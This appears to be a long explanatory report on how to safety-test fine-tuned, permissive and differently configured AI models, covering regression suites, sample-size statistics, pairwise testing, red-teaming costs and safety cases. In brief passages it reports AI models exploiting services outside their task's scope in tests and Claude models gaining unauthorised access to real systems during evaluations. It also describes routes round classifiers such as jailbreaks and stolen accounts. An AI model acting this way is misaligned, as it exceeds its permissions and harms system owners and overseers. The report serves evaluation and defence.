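A permissive version may score higher because fine-tuning added knowledge or because it reduced refusals. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% with all safeguards on and 2.0% without the system-level safeguards, which OpenAI removes for approved defenders on its Daybreak Blue tier. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Almost all of the difference on these requests came from the weights, so testing GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level safeguards would have been almost no help in predicting how GPT-5.6 Cyber would respond.

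The same problem affects scores that look like measures of skill. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, the model it came from, refused all of them on the Blue tier, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Because Astra refused the tasks, this comparison does not show whether it has the skill to complete them. OpenAI also compared the two models on tasks that Astra attempted, and GPT-6 Cyber still did better on most cyber tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). That comparison is fairer, although the tasks Astra attempted may not be typical. A helpful-only version of Astra would be a better baseline.

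Specialised training can also make a model worse at parts of its own specialism. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks this is because Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

#### Who tests these models

OpenAI can run every kind of test, because it has the weights, the training data and the original model. Before launching GPT-5.6 Cyber, it assessed the model separately under its Preparedness Framework and found that it reached the High threshold but not the Critical one. It also worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before deployment, but did not include the results in its announcement. Other outsiders depend on what OpenAI publishes, or on access as approved customers.

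The announcements from May to August report only cyber results, so they don't show whether training a model to refuse fewer cyber requests also made it more willing to help with, for example, biological weapons. OpenAI reported testing GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour as well as its skill, by giving it a chance to exploit a service outside the scope of its task. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided doing so in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to ETV Bharat. At those rates, 10,000 tests would produce about 7 violations by GPT-6 Cyber and 551 by GPT-5.6 Cyber.

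This is a big improvement for customers who switch models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cyber training, because the two models were also built from different general models. To isolate that effect, OpenAI would need to give GPT-6 Astra the same test.

### Customer fine-tuning through an API

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the customer supplies the data and the host keeps the weights. The host can run its full set of safety tests on the fine-tuned version, compare it with the original and look at its internal activations. The customer can test it only by sending inputs and reading outputs, but has a much better idea of who will use the product and what could go wrong.

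Hosts tend to screen the training data. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it used automated moderation to find unsafe examples in customers' data. This screening catches openly harmful material, but Wang and colleagues point out that harmless examples can weaken safety and still pass a toxicity filter. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, so OpenAI's checks at the time evidently didn't stop them.

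Little evidence is usually published about a customer's fine-tuned version. The system card covers the original model, and neither the host nor the customer has much reason to publish tests of a private product. A customer should ask the host which safety tests it runs after fine-tuning and whether it will share the results. If the host only screens the fine-tuning data, the customer has to do the regression testing. It may be legally unclear who has modified the model, so the host and customer should agree in the contract who does what.

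### Customer fine-tuning of downloaded weights

The original developer can't see what people do with a model's weights after downloading them. Seth and colleagues note that the person who fine-tunes the model is in the best position to test it. Anyone who later downloads the fine-tuned version can test it too, but they often don't know what data it was trained on.

No central tester could keep up with the number of fine-tuned models. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face tagged as derived from just four small base models. The published evidence for each is mostly its model card, a description written by whoever uploaded it. Only some of the cards that Han and Takahashi reviewed had notes on safety. A company that wants to use one of these models should treat it as untested unless the card gives results that the company can reproduce.

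The original developer can still do some useful testing before releasing the weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its High threshold. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst a skilled attacker could do, but it can't show whether, for example, a well-meaning company's version will still respond properly to a suicidal user.

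### A test sequence for one fine-tuned version

The invented developer from earlier offers a version of its main model fine-tuned for security work. Before training, it should write down which behaviours it wants to change. With a single refusal score, it couldn't distinguish more compliance with approved users' requests for exploits, which it may want, from more compliance with requests about nerve agents, which would be a failure.

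1. **Screen the data.** The developer removes openly harmful examples and checks what the rest imply about the assistant's intentions, since this mattered so much in the insecure code experiment. If it has the weights, it can also score each example with a method like the one from Wang and colleagues. They calculate how the example would change the weights in one training step. The score is the similarity of that change to a "danger" direction minus its similarity to a "safety" direction, added up across the parts of the model. An example with similarities of 0.04 and 0.01 in one part would get 0.03 for that part. Screening can reduce the risk but can't replace testing. When Guo and colleagues used two other methods to pick the Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, fine-tuned Llama models still gave unsafe replies to 53–71% of harmful requests.

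2. **Run a fixed regression suite.** This is a set of tests that the developer runs in exactly the same way on the original model and the fine-tuned version. It should cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and general ability. The test software also has to stay the same. GPT-5.5-Cyber's ExploitGym score was 39.5% in June, and GPT-5.6 Cyber's was 32.1% in November's coverage, which makes the newer model look weaker. But OpenAI had switched to a new implementation of the test by August, when it reported that GPT-5.6 Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

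3. **Test outside the trained domain.** For a security model, this means biology, self-harm, fraud, deception and open-ended questions about the model's aims. If the model will act as an agent, the developer should also test whether it stays within its instructions and permissions. Some of the prompts should resemble the training data in format, because Betley and colleagues saw more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in a format closer to code. Even so, no practical set of tests will reliably find behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger.

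4. **Check that the classifiers still fit.** A classifier that reads activations learned from the original model's activations, which fine-tuning may have shifted. Han and Takahashi cite conflicting research on how well such safety signals carry over to fine-tuned models. A classifier that reads text may also do worse if the new version writes differently, for example in shorter answers with less explanation. The developer should collect harmful and harmless outputs from the fine-tuned version and measure how many of each the classifier flags.

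5. **Release, repair or reject.** The developer should set the limits before it sees the results and apply them to each area separately. Suppose the suite has seven refusal benchmarks and the score on one falls from 98% to 56%, while the others don't change. The average falls by only 6 points, which might look acceptable. If the version fails, the developer can repair it and go back to step 2, or keep the original weights and try to get the behaviour it wants with a system prompt.

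A developer that tests only the output classifier after fine-tuning a model could badly underestimate the increase in harmful answers reaching users. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to 2% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 95% of those answers. Users then receive harmful answers to 0.1% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning raises the model's rate to 60% and the classifier still catches 95%, users receive harmful answers to 3% of these requests. If the classifier now catches only 85%, the figure is 9%, or 90 times the original. Testing the classifier alone would show only the fall from 95% to 85%.

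A customer who fine-tunes through an API can do most of this but must rely on the host for activation classifiers and for any data screening that uses the weights. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights can do all of it, though they may have no classifier to check unless they add one.

### Repairing a version that fails

The software library from Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs, a company research lab, covers four families of methods for repairing damaged models. They counted more than thirty methods, but researchers have mostly tested each one on a different model and scored it in a different way, so the published success rates are hard to compare.

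| Repair | What it needs | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the finished weights | The fine-tuned model and reference models | Anyone with the weights | Targeted patches depend on finding the right part of the weights to change |
| Repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint | The original model and the training data | Whoever did the fine-tuning | Takes hours of training, and rarely possible for someone else's model |
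| Unlearning | The fine-tuned model, with examples to forget and to keep | Anyone with the weights who can specify the harm | May only suppress the behaviour, which light fine-tuning can bring back |
| Steering the model's activations while it runs | The model and pre-computed adjustments | Whoever runs the model | Leaves the weights unchanged, so it protects nobody who runs them without it |

Simple retraining can work surprisingly well. Guo and colleagues brought the rate of unsafe replies back to 0% with only 10 safety examples after the 100-example fine-tuning, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. The models mostly kept their general ability, though one repaired Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ. But four of the six models had also scored 0% before fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised their rate. A repaired model could be just as fragile, so the customer can't assume the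 repair will survive further fine-tuning.

Han and Takahashi tried a patch that they could calculate once from the original model and apply to many of its derivatives. On the Llama models, it raised the average score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost. The average across all four areas recovered only 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost. On the Qwen models, the patch also improved resistance to misuse, but it reduced general ability or willingness to answer harmless requests more than it did on the Llama models. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch works against attackers who adapt to it.

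Any repair that makes a model refuse more can look better than it is, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on most of the refusal benchmarks that Seth and colleagues use. They warn against treating a higher average as certification. This is a particular problem for a permissive cyber version, where a general repair might restore the refusals that the developer deliberately trained away. The developer would need a repair that restores refusals about biology without affecting authorised security work, and would have to test both.

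## How many tests each configuration needs

Proxy evidence can cover some configurations, and a fine-tuned version needs its own regression suite. In both cases, the number of times the developer should run each test depends mostly on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. To be 95% confident that one configuration fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, the developer needs about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. Doing this separately for all 24 configurations in the invented example takes about 72,000 tests, or 148,000 if the developer wants to be 95% confident in all 24 claims at once.

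A computer can run that many short prompts without much trouble. Expert red-teaming is much harder to repeat, and passing every prompt doesn't show how well a configuration resists someone trying to break it.

### The formula for a clean run

Suppose a configuration fails on a proportion *p* of requests. It passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the configuration will pass 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 clean tests are very weak evidence. The developer needs enough tests that a configuration this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

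(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 tests. "95% confidence" here describes how rarely a bad configuration would pass. It isn't the probability that a passing configuration is safe, which also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

By the rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. In the APIsec Research Labs preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 tests without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect score on it couldn't support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for one configuration.

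For fine-tuned models, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a method that could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The tester makes failures more common by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model's output scores, measures the altered model's failure rate, and extrapolates from it to estimate the rate for the unaltered fine-tuned model. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the extrapolation.

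### From one configuration to 24

If the developer makes a separate claim about each configuration, it needs 2,995 tests for each one. A joint claim that all of them are under the limit needs more tests per configuration. The usual method is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among the claims. With 24 claims, each gets 0.05 ÷ 24, or about 0.2%. The chance that at least one claim is wrong can't exceed the sum of these error probabilities, so it stays at or below 5% even if the results are correlated. Putting 0.05 ÷ 24 into the formula in place of 0.05 gives 6,171 tests per configuration.

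| Configurations | Tests each, separate claims | Total | Tests each, joint claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 12 (live) | 2,995 | 35,940 | 5,478 | 65,736 |
| 24 (possible) | 2,995 | 71,880 | 6,171 | 148,104 |
| 48 (with a second effort setting) | 2,995 | 143,760 | 6,864 | 329,472 |

The developer needs the larger totals if it releases whichever configurations pass. Suppose all 24 failed on exactly 1 in 1,000 requests. With 2,995 tests each, there would be about a 71% chance that at least one passed. But if the developer releases nothing unless all 24 pass, 2,995 tests each are enough, because any bad configuration would have to pass its own tests before anything was released.

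That all-or-nothing rule is very hard to satisfy. Suppose every configuration has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requests, ten times better than the limit. Over 71,880 tests, the developer should expect about seven failures and has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing none. It should therefore decide in advance how many failures to allow. Allowing one per configuration raises the number of tests each needs to about 4,740, and raises the chance that one of these fairly safe configurations passes from 74% to 92%. If the developer decides to allow a failure only after seeing one, the 95% figure no longer holds.

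### Tests that are less independent than they look

The formula assumes that each test provides new information. Test writers often produce many variations on one scenario, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The developer needs roughly 5,700 prompts to get as much information as 2,995 independent ones would provide. For 24 configurations, the total is about 137,000.

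Running the same prompt repeatedly has a similar problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. Treating these as 400 independent results made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, about 2.9 times too small. More attempts improve the estimate for those 20 tasks, but they can't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

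Repeating a prompt helps when a developer wants to know how a model handles that particular prompt. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 answers only 92.5% of the time. A developer with a fixed budget should usually test new prompts to estimate an overall failure rate, and repeat prompts to get a reliable verdict on a few critical requests.

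It also has to report which of these it counted. Kaur describes a test in Anthropic's Claude 2 model card in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful answer. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so a reader can't work out how often a user would have received a harmful one.

### False alarms

Regression tests can also raise false alarms. A regression test raises an alarm if a variant looks worse than the original by more than chance would easily explain. At the 5% level, it raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. If the developer runs 24 independent tests on 24 configurations that are all fine, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or 71%. Comparing every configuration with every other, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*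 (2026) describes as the natural first idea, would take 276 comparisons and produce about 14 false alarms on average.

A team that gets false alarms every week will probably start ignoring them. A Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes real regressions harder to detect. For 40 comparisons, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that the correction multiplies the required sample size by about 2.11. The same calculation for 24 comparisons gives a factor of about 2. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

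The starting number of tests is already high, because detecting a difference between two failure rates takes many more tests than setting an upper limit on one. Kaur estimates that testing each model on 3,679 prompts gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Supporting an upper limit of 1% takes only 299 tests with no failures.

Testing both versions on the same prompts helps because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. But it also makes the comparisons depend on each other, and Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that corrections like Bonferroni can then be needlessly strict.

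The developer can do less testing by keeping the 5% level and rerunning each test that raises an alarm, using new prompts. A false alarm then counts only if it happens twice, so the chance of getting one from any of the 24 falls to about 6%, and the developer has to rerun only one or two tests on average. But a real regression must also show up twice. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, both will detect it 64% of the time.

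### Pooling results across configurations

The developer can reduce the work by using results from one configuration to help estimate the failure rate of another. The crudest way is to pool all the results. If 2,995 tests spread over 24 configurations, about 125 each, produce no failures, they support the claim that the *average* failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But one configuration could fail on 1 in 42 requests and the average would still be below 1 in 1,000 if the other 23 never failed.

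A more careful approach is to fit a hierarchical model, which estimates each configuration's failure rate and how much the configurations differ. It pulls each estimate towards the group average, most strongly where there is little data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, for expensive evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. They also argue that it doesn't need a separate correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything together.

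There is decent evidence that hierarchical models make better use of scarce data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on an agentic benchmark. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the other method that accounted for how results were grouped.

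The main assumption is that the developer has no reason, before testing, to expect one configuration to be worse than another. Suppose one configuration fails 3 of 300 tests, a rate of 1%, and the other 23 pass all of theirs. If the statistical model gives the group average as much weight as 300 tests, the estimate for the failing configuration falls to about 0.5%. This lower estimate is sensible if the three failures were bad luck, but dangerous if this is the only configuration without a cyber classifier.

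Averages can also hide opposing effects. In the scaffold study by Gringras, a pooled estimate for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 would have shown almost no effect of map-reduce on sycophancy, because it had large, opposite effects on the two models.

The invented developer should therefore pool results only within each combination of weights and classifier level, where the four configurations differ only in their prompts and tools. Before pooling, it can check how much their results vary. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows how to estimate variation between configurations, such as different prompt templates, from a small number of trials. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, also separates the sources of variation in benchmark results. These methods work less well for very rare failures.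 If almost every result is a pass, the data contain little information about how much the configurations differ, so the estimate depends heavily on the developer's initial assumptions.

### Testing every pair of settings

Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings. They often use pairwise testing, which picks a small set of configurations so that every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. Testers call such a set a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several free and commercial tools that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

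Six configurations are enough for the invented developer's four settings:

| | Weights | Classifier level | System prompt | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main | Strict | Chat | Search |
| 2 | Fine-tuned | Strict | Coding | Search and code |
| 3 | Main | Intermediate | Chat | Search and code |
| 4 | Fine-tuned | Intermediate | Coding | Search |
| 5 | Main | Loose | Coding | Search |
| 6 | Fine-tuned | Loose | Chat | Search and code |

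No smaller set would cover every pair, because the two sets of weights and three classifier levels alone make six pairs, and each configuration contains only one of them. Running 2,995 tests on each of the six configurations takes 17,970 tests, a quarter of the original total. The reduction grows quickly with the number of settings. *FairSense* (2025) gives an example with ten on–off settings, where 12 of the 1,024 possible configurations cover every pair.

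According to *TestifAI* (2026), the method assumes that most failures come from interactions between only a few settings. Pairwise testing can miss a failure that depends on three settings. The six configurations above cover 24 of the 44 three-way combinations. The 20 they miss include the fine-tuned version with the loose classifier and the coding prompt, which is probably the most useful combination for an attacker. Covering all 44 would take 12 configurations, half of the full set.

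Another problem is that only three of the table's six configurations are live. The developer offers the main model at the strict and intermediate levels and the fine-tuned version at the loose level, so nobody can use configurations 2, 4 or 5. A better table would treat weights and classifier level as one setting with three values. It would still need six configurations, but all of them could be live, and they could include the fine-tuned version with the coding prompt. *M³-Test* (2026), which examines this kind of testing for models that answer questions about images, makes the general point that the guarantee depends on how the tester divides a system into settings.

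Pairwise testing also requires more runs per configuration for AI models than for most software. A software fault usually appears every time the faulty combination runs, so one run is enough to find it. But if a combination of settings makes a model fail 1% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 99% of the time. Thousands of clean tests on the six chosen configurations would make it less likely that some pair of settings causes frequent failures, but they wouldn't set a limit on the failure rate of the other configurations.

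### Testing only what a change could affect

After a change, the developer can skip tests whose results the change shouldn't alter. Suppose the developer has 2,995 tests in each of ten areas, such as fraud and self-harm. Repeating them all on 24 configurations would take 718,800 tests. If the developer edits the coding prompt, which only 12 configurations use, and expects the edit to affect only three areas, it needs 107,820 tests, or 15% of the total.

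This assumes that the developer knows what the change could affect, which is often wrong for AI models. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals, and a cyber classifier can change how easily an attacker hijacks an agent. A developer who changes how a scaffold divides up questions might reasonably skip the tests for social bias, but in the scaffold study, map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it divided questions. Gringras found the options in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that split the questions, but in no more than five inputs at any position among the calls that answered the parts.

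A sensible precaution is to run a small sample of the tests whose results the developer expects to stay the same. In the coding prompt example, running 299 tests in each of the other seven areas on each of the 12 changed configurations would add about 25,000 tests. In each area, this would give a 95% chance of detecting a new failure that happens 1% of the time. It would usually miss a failure that happens 1 in 10,000 times.

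### Why the figures don't cover deliberate attack

All these calculations assume that the test prompts resemble the requests a configuration will receive. For ordinary use, the developer can approximate those requests fairly closely by sampling past conversations. But an attacker chooses inputs because they are likely to cause a failure. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one set of inputs places no limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two sets are similar.

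Suppose 1 in 1,000 phrasings of a dangerous request gets past the safeguards. Someone who tries 1,000 unrelated phrasings has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. They may then be able to reuse it, in which case the safeguards could fail on close to 100% of their requests, even though the failure rate for random phrasings is still 0.1%.

The developer also can't treat each request in a red-teaming campaign as a separate test, because testers choose each request based on the last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A new trial requires starting over with a different tester or a fresh automated run.

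A single campaign can still be strong evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If they don't break the model they are testing, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with no failures to get the same evidence, if an unsafe model failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. But if the testers would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, not breaking the model reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

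These percentages are invented, and a developer would have to estimate its own by running the same campaign on a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results. A developer with relaxed variants already has a good candidate for the unsafe model. If red-teamers can't get a working exploit even with the classifiers off, their failure with the classifiers on shows very little about the classifiers.

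### What red-teaming costs

According to Anthropic's 5.1 system card, Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 during roughly 74 hours of red-teaming. Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and couldn't produce anything that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Repeating Trajectory Labs' effort for 24 configurations would take about 156,000 requests and 1,776 hours. The number of requests is manageable and close to the 148,000 tests for the joint claim. The hours are a much bigger problem, at about 44 weeks of full-time work for one expert.

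Automation can take over part of this. Anthropic's automated attacker can call a model up to 400 times, check which attempts the safeguards blocked, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. Anthropic ran it eight times per model. Before the 5.1 tests, staff had to remove two broken tasks, write seven new ones and upgrade the grader. But they only have to do that maintenance once, however many configurations they test, so each extra configuration mostly takes computing time.

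| Work | What one more configuration adds | How much automation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Running fixed prompts | A little computing time | Almost completely |
| Running an automated attacker | Computing time, and expert review of apparent successes | A lot |
| Scoring answers | Computing time, and a sample of human labels | A lot |
| Long agentic tasks | Sometimes hundreds of dollars per attempt | It saves labour but can still be expensive |
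| Manual red-teaming | Tens of hours, if the safeguards differ | Partly |
| Trials with human participants | Nothing if the weights and tools are the same; otherwise perhaps a new trial | Very little |

Adaptive stopping can reduce the computation needed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions, which takes a million model calls. Running it on 24 configurations would take 24 million. Pilditch's software stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, and it removed 57–97% of the planned trials in nine experiments. However, its target was an interval five percentage points wide, and the lowest success rate in the experiments was about 5%. It wouldn't remove the need for 2,995 clean tests, because a claim about very rare failures depends on completing all of them.

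Agentic tasks can be expensive even without human labour. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At an assumed $200 per attempt, 2,995 attempts would cost about $600,000 for one configuration and $14 million for 24. For these tasks, a developer will usually have to accept a much weaker claim or pool its results.

AI models can score most answers, but people have to label a sample to correct for the AI judge's bias. Arawjo found that statistical tests run directly on an AI judge's scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels, so labelling a separate sample for each of the 24 configurations would take at least 360. The judge's mistakes also weaken claims about rare failures. If it misses one failure in five, 2,995 tests with no detected failures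 support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 800.

Experts are hardest to replace when someone has to invent a new attack or decide whether an apparent success matters. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1, and reviewers had to read the transcripts to find that in one, the model had only identified and patched a vulnerability, which Anthropic allows. Uplift trials are even harder to automate because they measure what people can do, and a developer can't get more participants just by buying more computing time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared participants who had an AI model with participants who had only the internet, and used a hierarchical model to pool results across its five tasks.

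The invented developer should therefore divide its testing budget unevenly. It can run short automated tests on all 12 live configurations, which takes about 36,000 tests per area to support a separate claim about each configuration. Expert red-teaming should cover each distinct set of safeguards. There are only three live combinations of weights and classifier level, so an effort like Trajectory Labs' on all three would take about 222 hours, plus some time for prompts and tools that might open a new route of attack.

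## Writing a safety case that covers several configurations

To justify a release, a developer needs to explain why its test results support it. If two configurations have identical weights, the developer can usually write one safety case for both. The developer can use the same claims about what the model is able to do, but needs a new argument wherever the original one relied on a safeguard that one configuration lacks. The main difficulty is finding every place where this happens.

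### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case connects claims to evidence through arguments. Here is a small invented example:

- **Claim:** Members of the public can rarely get a working exploit from the model.
- **Evidence:** The cyber classifier blocked 990 of 1,000 test requests for exploits.
- **Argument:** The test requests resembled those that attackers send, and the classifier had the same settings that the public gets.

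Suppose the developer then turns the classifier off for a security firm. The evidence is still accurate, because the classifier did block 990 requests. But the argument doesn't apply to the firm's staff, because the classifier doesn't screen their requests. A reviewer who only checked whether the test results were recent would miss this.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two components, an objective and a scope. In its sample case, the objective is to keep the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million a year. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including who has access and which safeguards are on. Reviewers should assume that a system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. A relaxed variant outside the scope of the public version's case therefore has no safety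 case yet, even if the two differ by a single setting.

### One case for two configurations

In the earlier example, a developer leaves its cyber classifier on for the public and turns it off for 500 vetted firms. Its main claim could be that the combined risk of a serious cyberattack from both configurations is below a stated limit. If it applied the same limit to each configuration separately, the total risk could be twice as high as intended.

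| Supporting claim | Evidence for the public version | With the cyber classifier off | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests found the most the model can do in cybersecurity | Capability tests with safeguards off | The same tests | Shared |
| Outsiders are unlikely to steal the weights | Security review | The same review | Shared |
| The model rarely gives dangerous help in biology | Tests of the biology classifier | The same tests, plus a short check that the classifier still works on its own | Shared after a check |
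| The model rarely attacks systems outside its task | Behaviour tests with the cyber classifier on | The same tests with it off | New evidence |
| Attackers rarely hijack the model through material it reads | Prompt injection tests with fallback | The same tests without cyber fallback | New evidence |
| People planning a cyberattack rarely get useful help | Tests and red-teaming of the classifier | Evidence about vetting, account security and monitoring | Replaced |
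| The public can't reach the relaxed configuration | Tests of access controls | Not applicable | New claim |

A cyber classifier might block an attack that the model starts on its own, so it may affect the claim about attacking other systems. This is easy to overlook because developers install these classifiers to stop people from misusing the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, deliberately run without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The safeguards might not have prevented these incidents, but they are a good reason to repeat the behaviour tests with the classifier off.

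The last claim in the table is new because the public version's safety now depends on keeping the two groups of users apart. The developer also has to include indirect access, such as Enterprise customers' use of Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security.

#### What vetting has to show

To replace the classifier, the developer needs evidence for at least four statements:

1. Applicants are who they say they are.
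2. Their firms have a genuine need for the work that the classifier would block.
3. Only approved people use the accounts.
4. The developer would notice an approved person preparing an attack, and would cut off access in time.

Identity documents support only the first claim. For the second, the developer could hire testers to apply on behalf of a fake security firm and see whether the firm is approved. The third needs evidence about logins and shared accounts, and the fourth needs tests of the monitoring.

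An attacker usually has to get each request past a classifier, but someone who has wrongly passed vetting can get answers to every request until the developer closes the account. If the 500 firms have 20,000 engineers between them and 1 in 10,000 wants to misuse the model, there are two such people. A vetting process could work very well and still miss both, so the developer can't leave out the fourth statement.

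### What changes in the 2025 misuse case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give a detailed argument for the safety of a hypothetical AI assistant. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer then uses that time to model how many attackers would give up and to estimate how much the assistant adds to the risk of misuse.

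The case is about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A relaxed cyber variant needs a case about at least two other kinds of attacker: an outsider who steals an approved account, and a skilled employee of an approved firm. This table shows which inputs the developer could keep, assuming the outsider is also a novice.

| Input | Outsider with a stolen account | Skilled insider |
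|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | New estimate | New estimate |
| Time an attacker is willing to spend | Keep | New estimate |
| Damage from a successful attack | Keep | New estimate, as insiders may know better targets |
| Chance of success without the AI | Keep | Higher |
| Chance of success with no safeguards | Keep | New estimate for skilled people |
| Useful requests per day | Keep | New estimate |
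| Time spent getting round safeguards | Replace with the time needed to get into an account | Close to zero |

The last input changes the most. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, an attacker who needs *r* requests and can use *Q* of them a day does *r* ÷ *Q* days of useful work and spends another *E*(*r*) days getting those requests past the safeguards. The attacker's chance of success is the same as it would be after *r* ÷ *Q* days with no safeguards.

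Suppose an attack needs 60 requests and the attacker can use three a day, so the work itself takes 20 days. On the public version, getting each request past the classifier takes an extra day, so the attack takes 80 days. Stealing an account takes 15 days, after which nothing blocks the requests, so that route takes 35 days. An insider needs only 20 days.

Now suppose that anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gives up early has none. If 5% of attackers would spend 80 days, 25% would spend 35 and 40% would spend 20, the results are:

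| Route | Days needed | Attackers who would finish | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | 80 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Stolen account | 35 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Insider | 20 | 40% | 4% |

With these invented figures, 40 attempts through stolen accounts would produce as many successful attacks as 200 attempts on the public version. The relaxed variant could therefore add less risk overall only if far fewer people attack through it. The developer can't assume that fewer will, because an attacker who can choose between the two routes will probably take the easier one.

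The time limit for fixing problems also changes. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month. That was fast enough in their simulation, where risk took three months to pass the threshold after someone released a universal jailbreak. But the account thief in this example finishes 20 days after getting in, so a developer that took a month to close the account would be too late.

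Turning off the classifier could also weaken two other safeguards in their case. The developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and it relies on the classifiers to log those requests. It also uses jailbreaks found by the output classifier to help patch vulnerabilities. It would be much safer to stop the classifier from blocking the firms' requests but let it keep logging them.

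In the original case, identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account, but in the relaxed variant they also have to support a claim about the user's purpose. A separate red team in the original case tests how hard it is to get round the bans, and the developer could extend that exercise to cover false applications. The developer would still need expert judgement about how hard it is to steal real accounts, since the red team can't legally try it.

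### Separate cases, shared modules or a statement of changes

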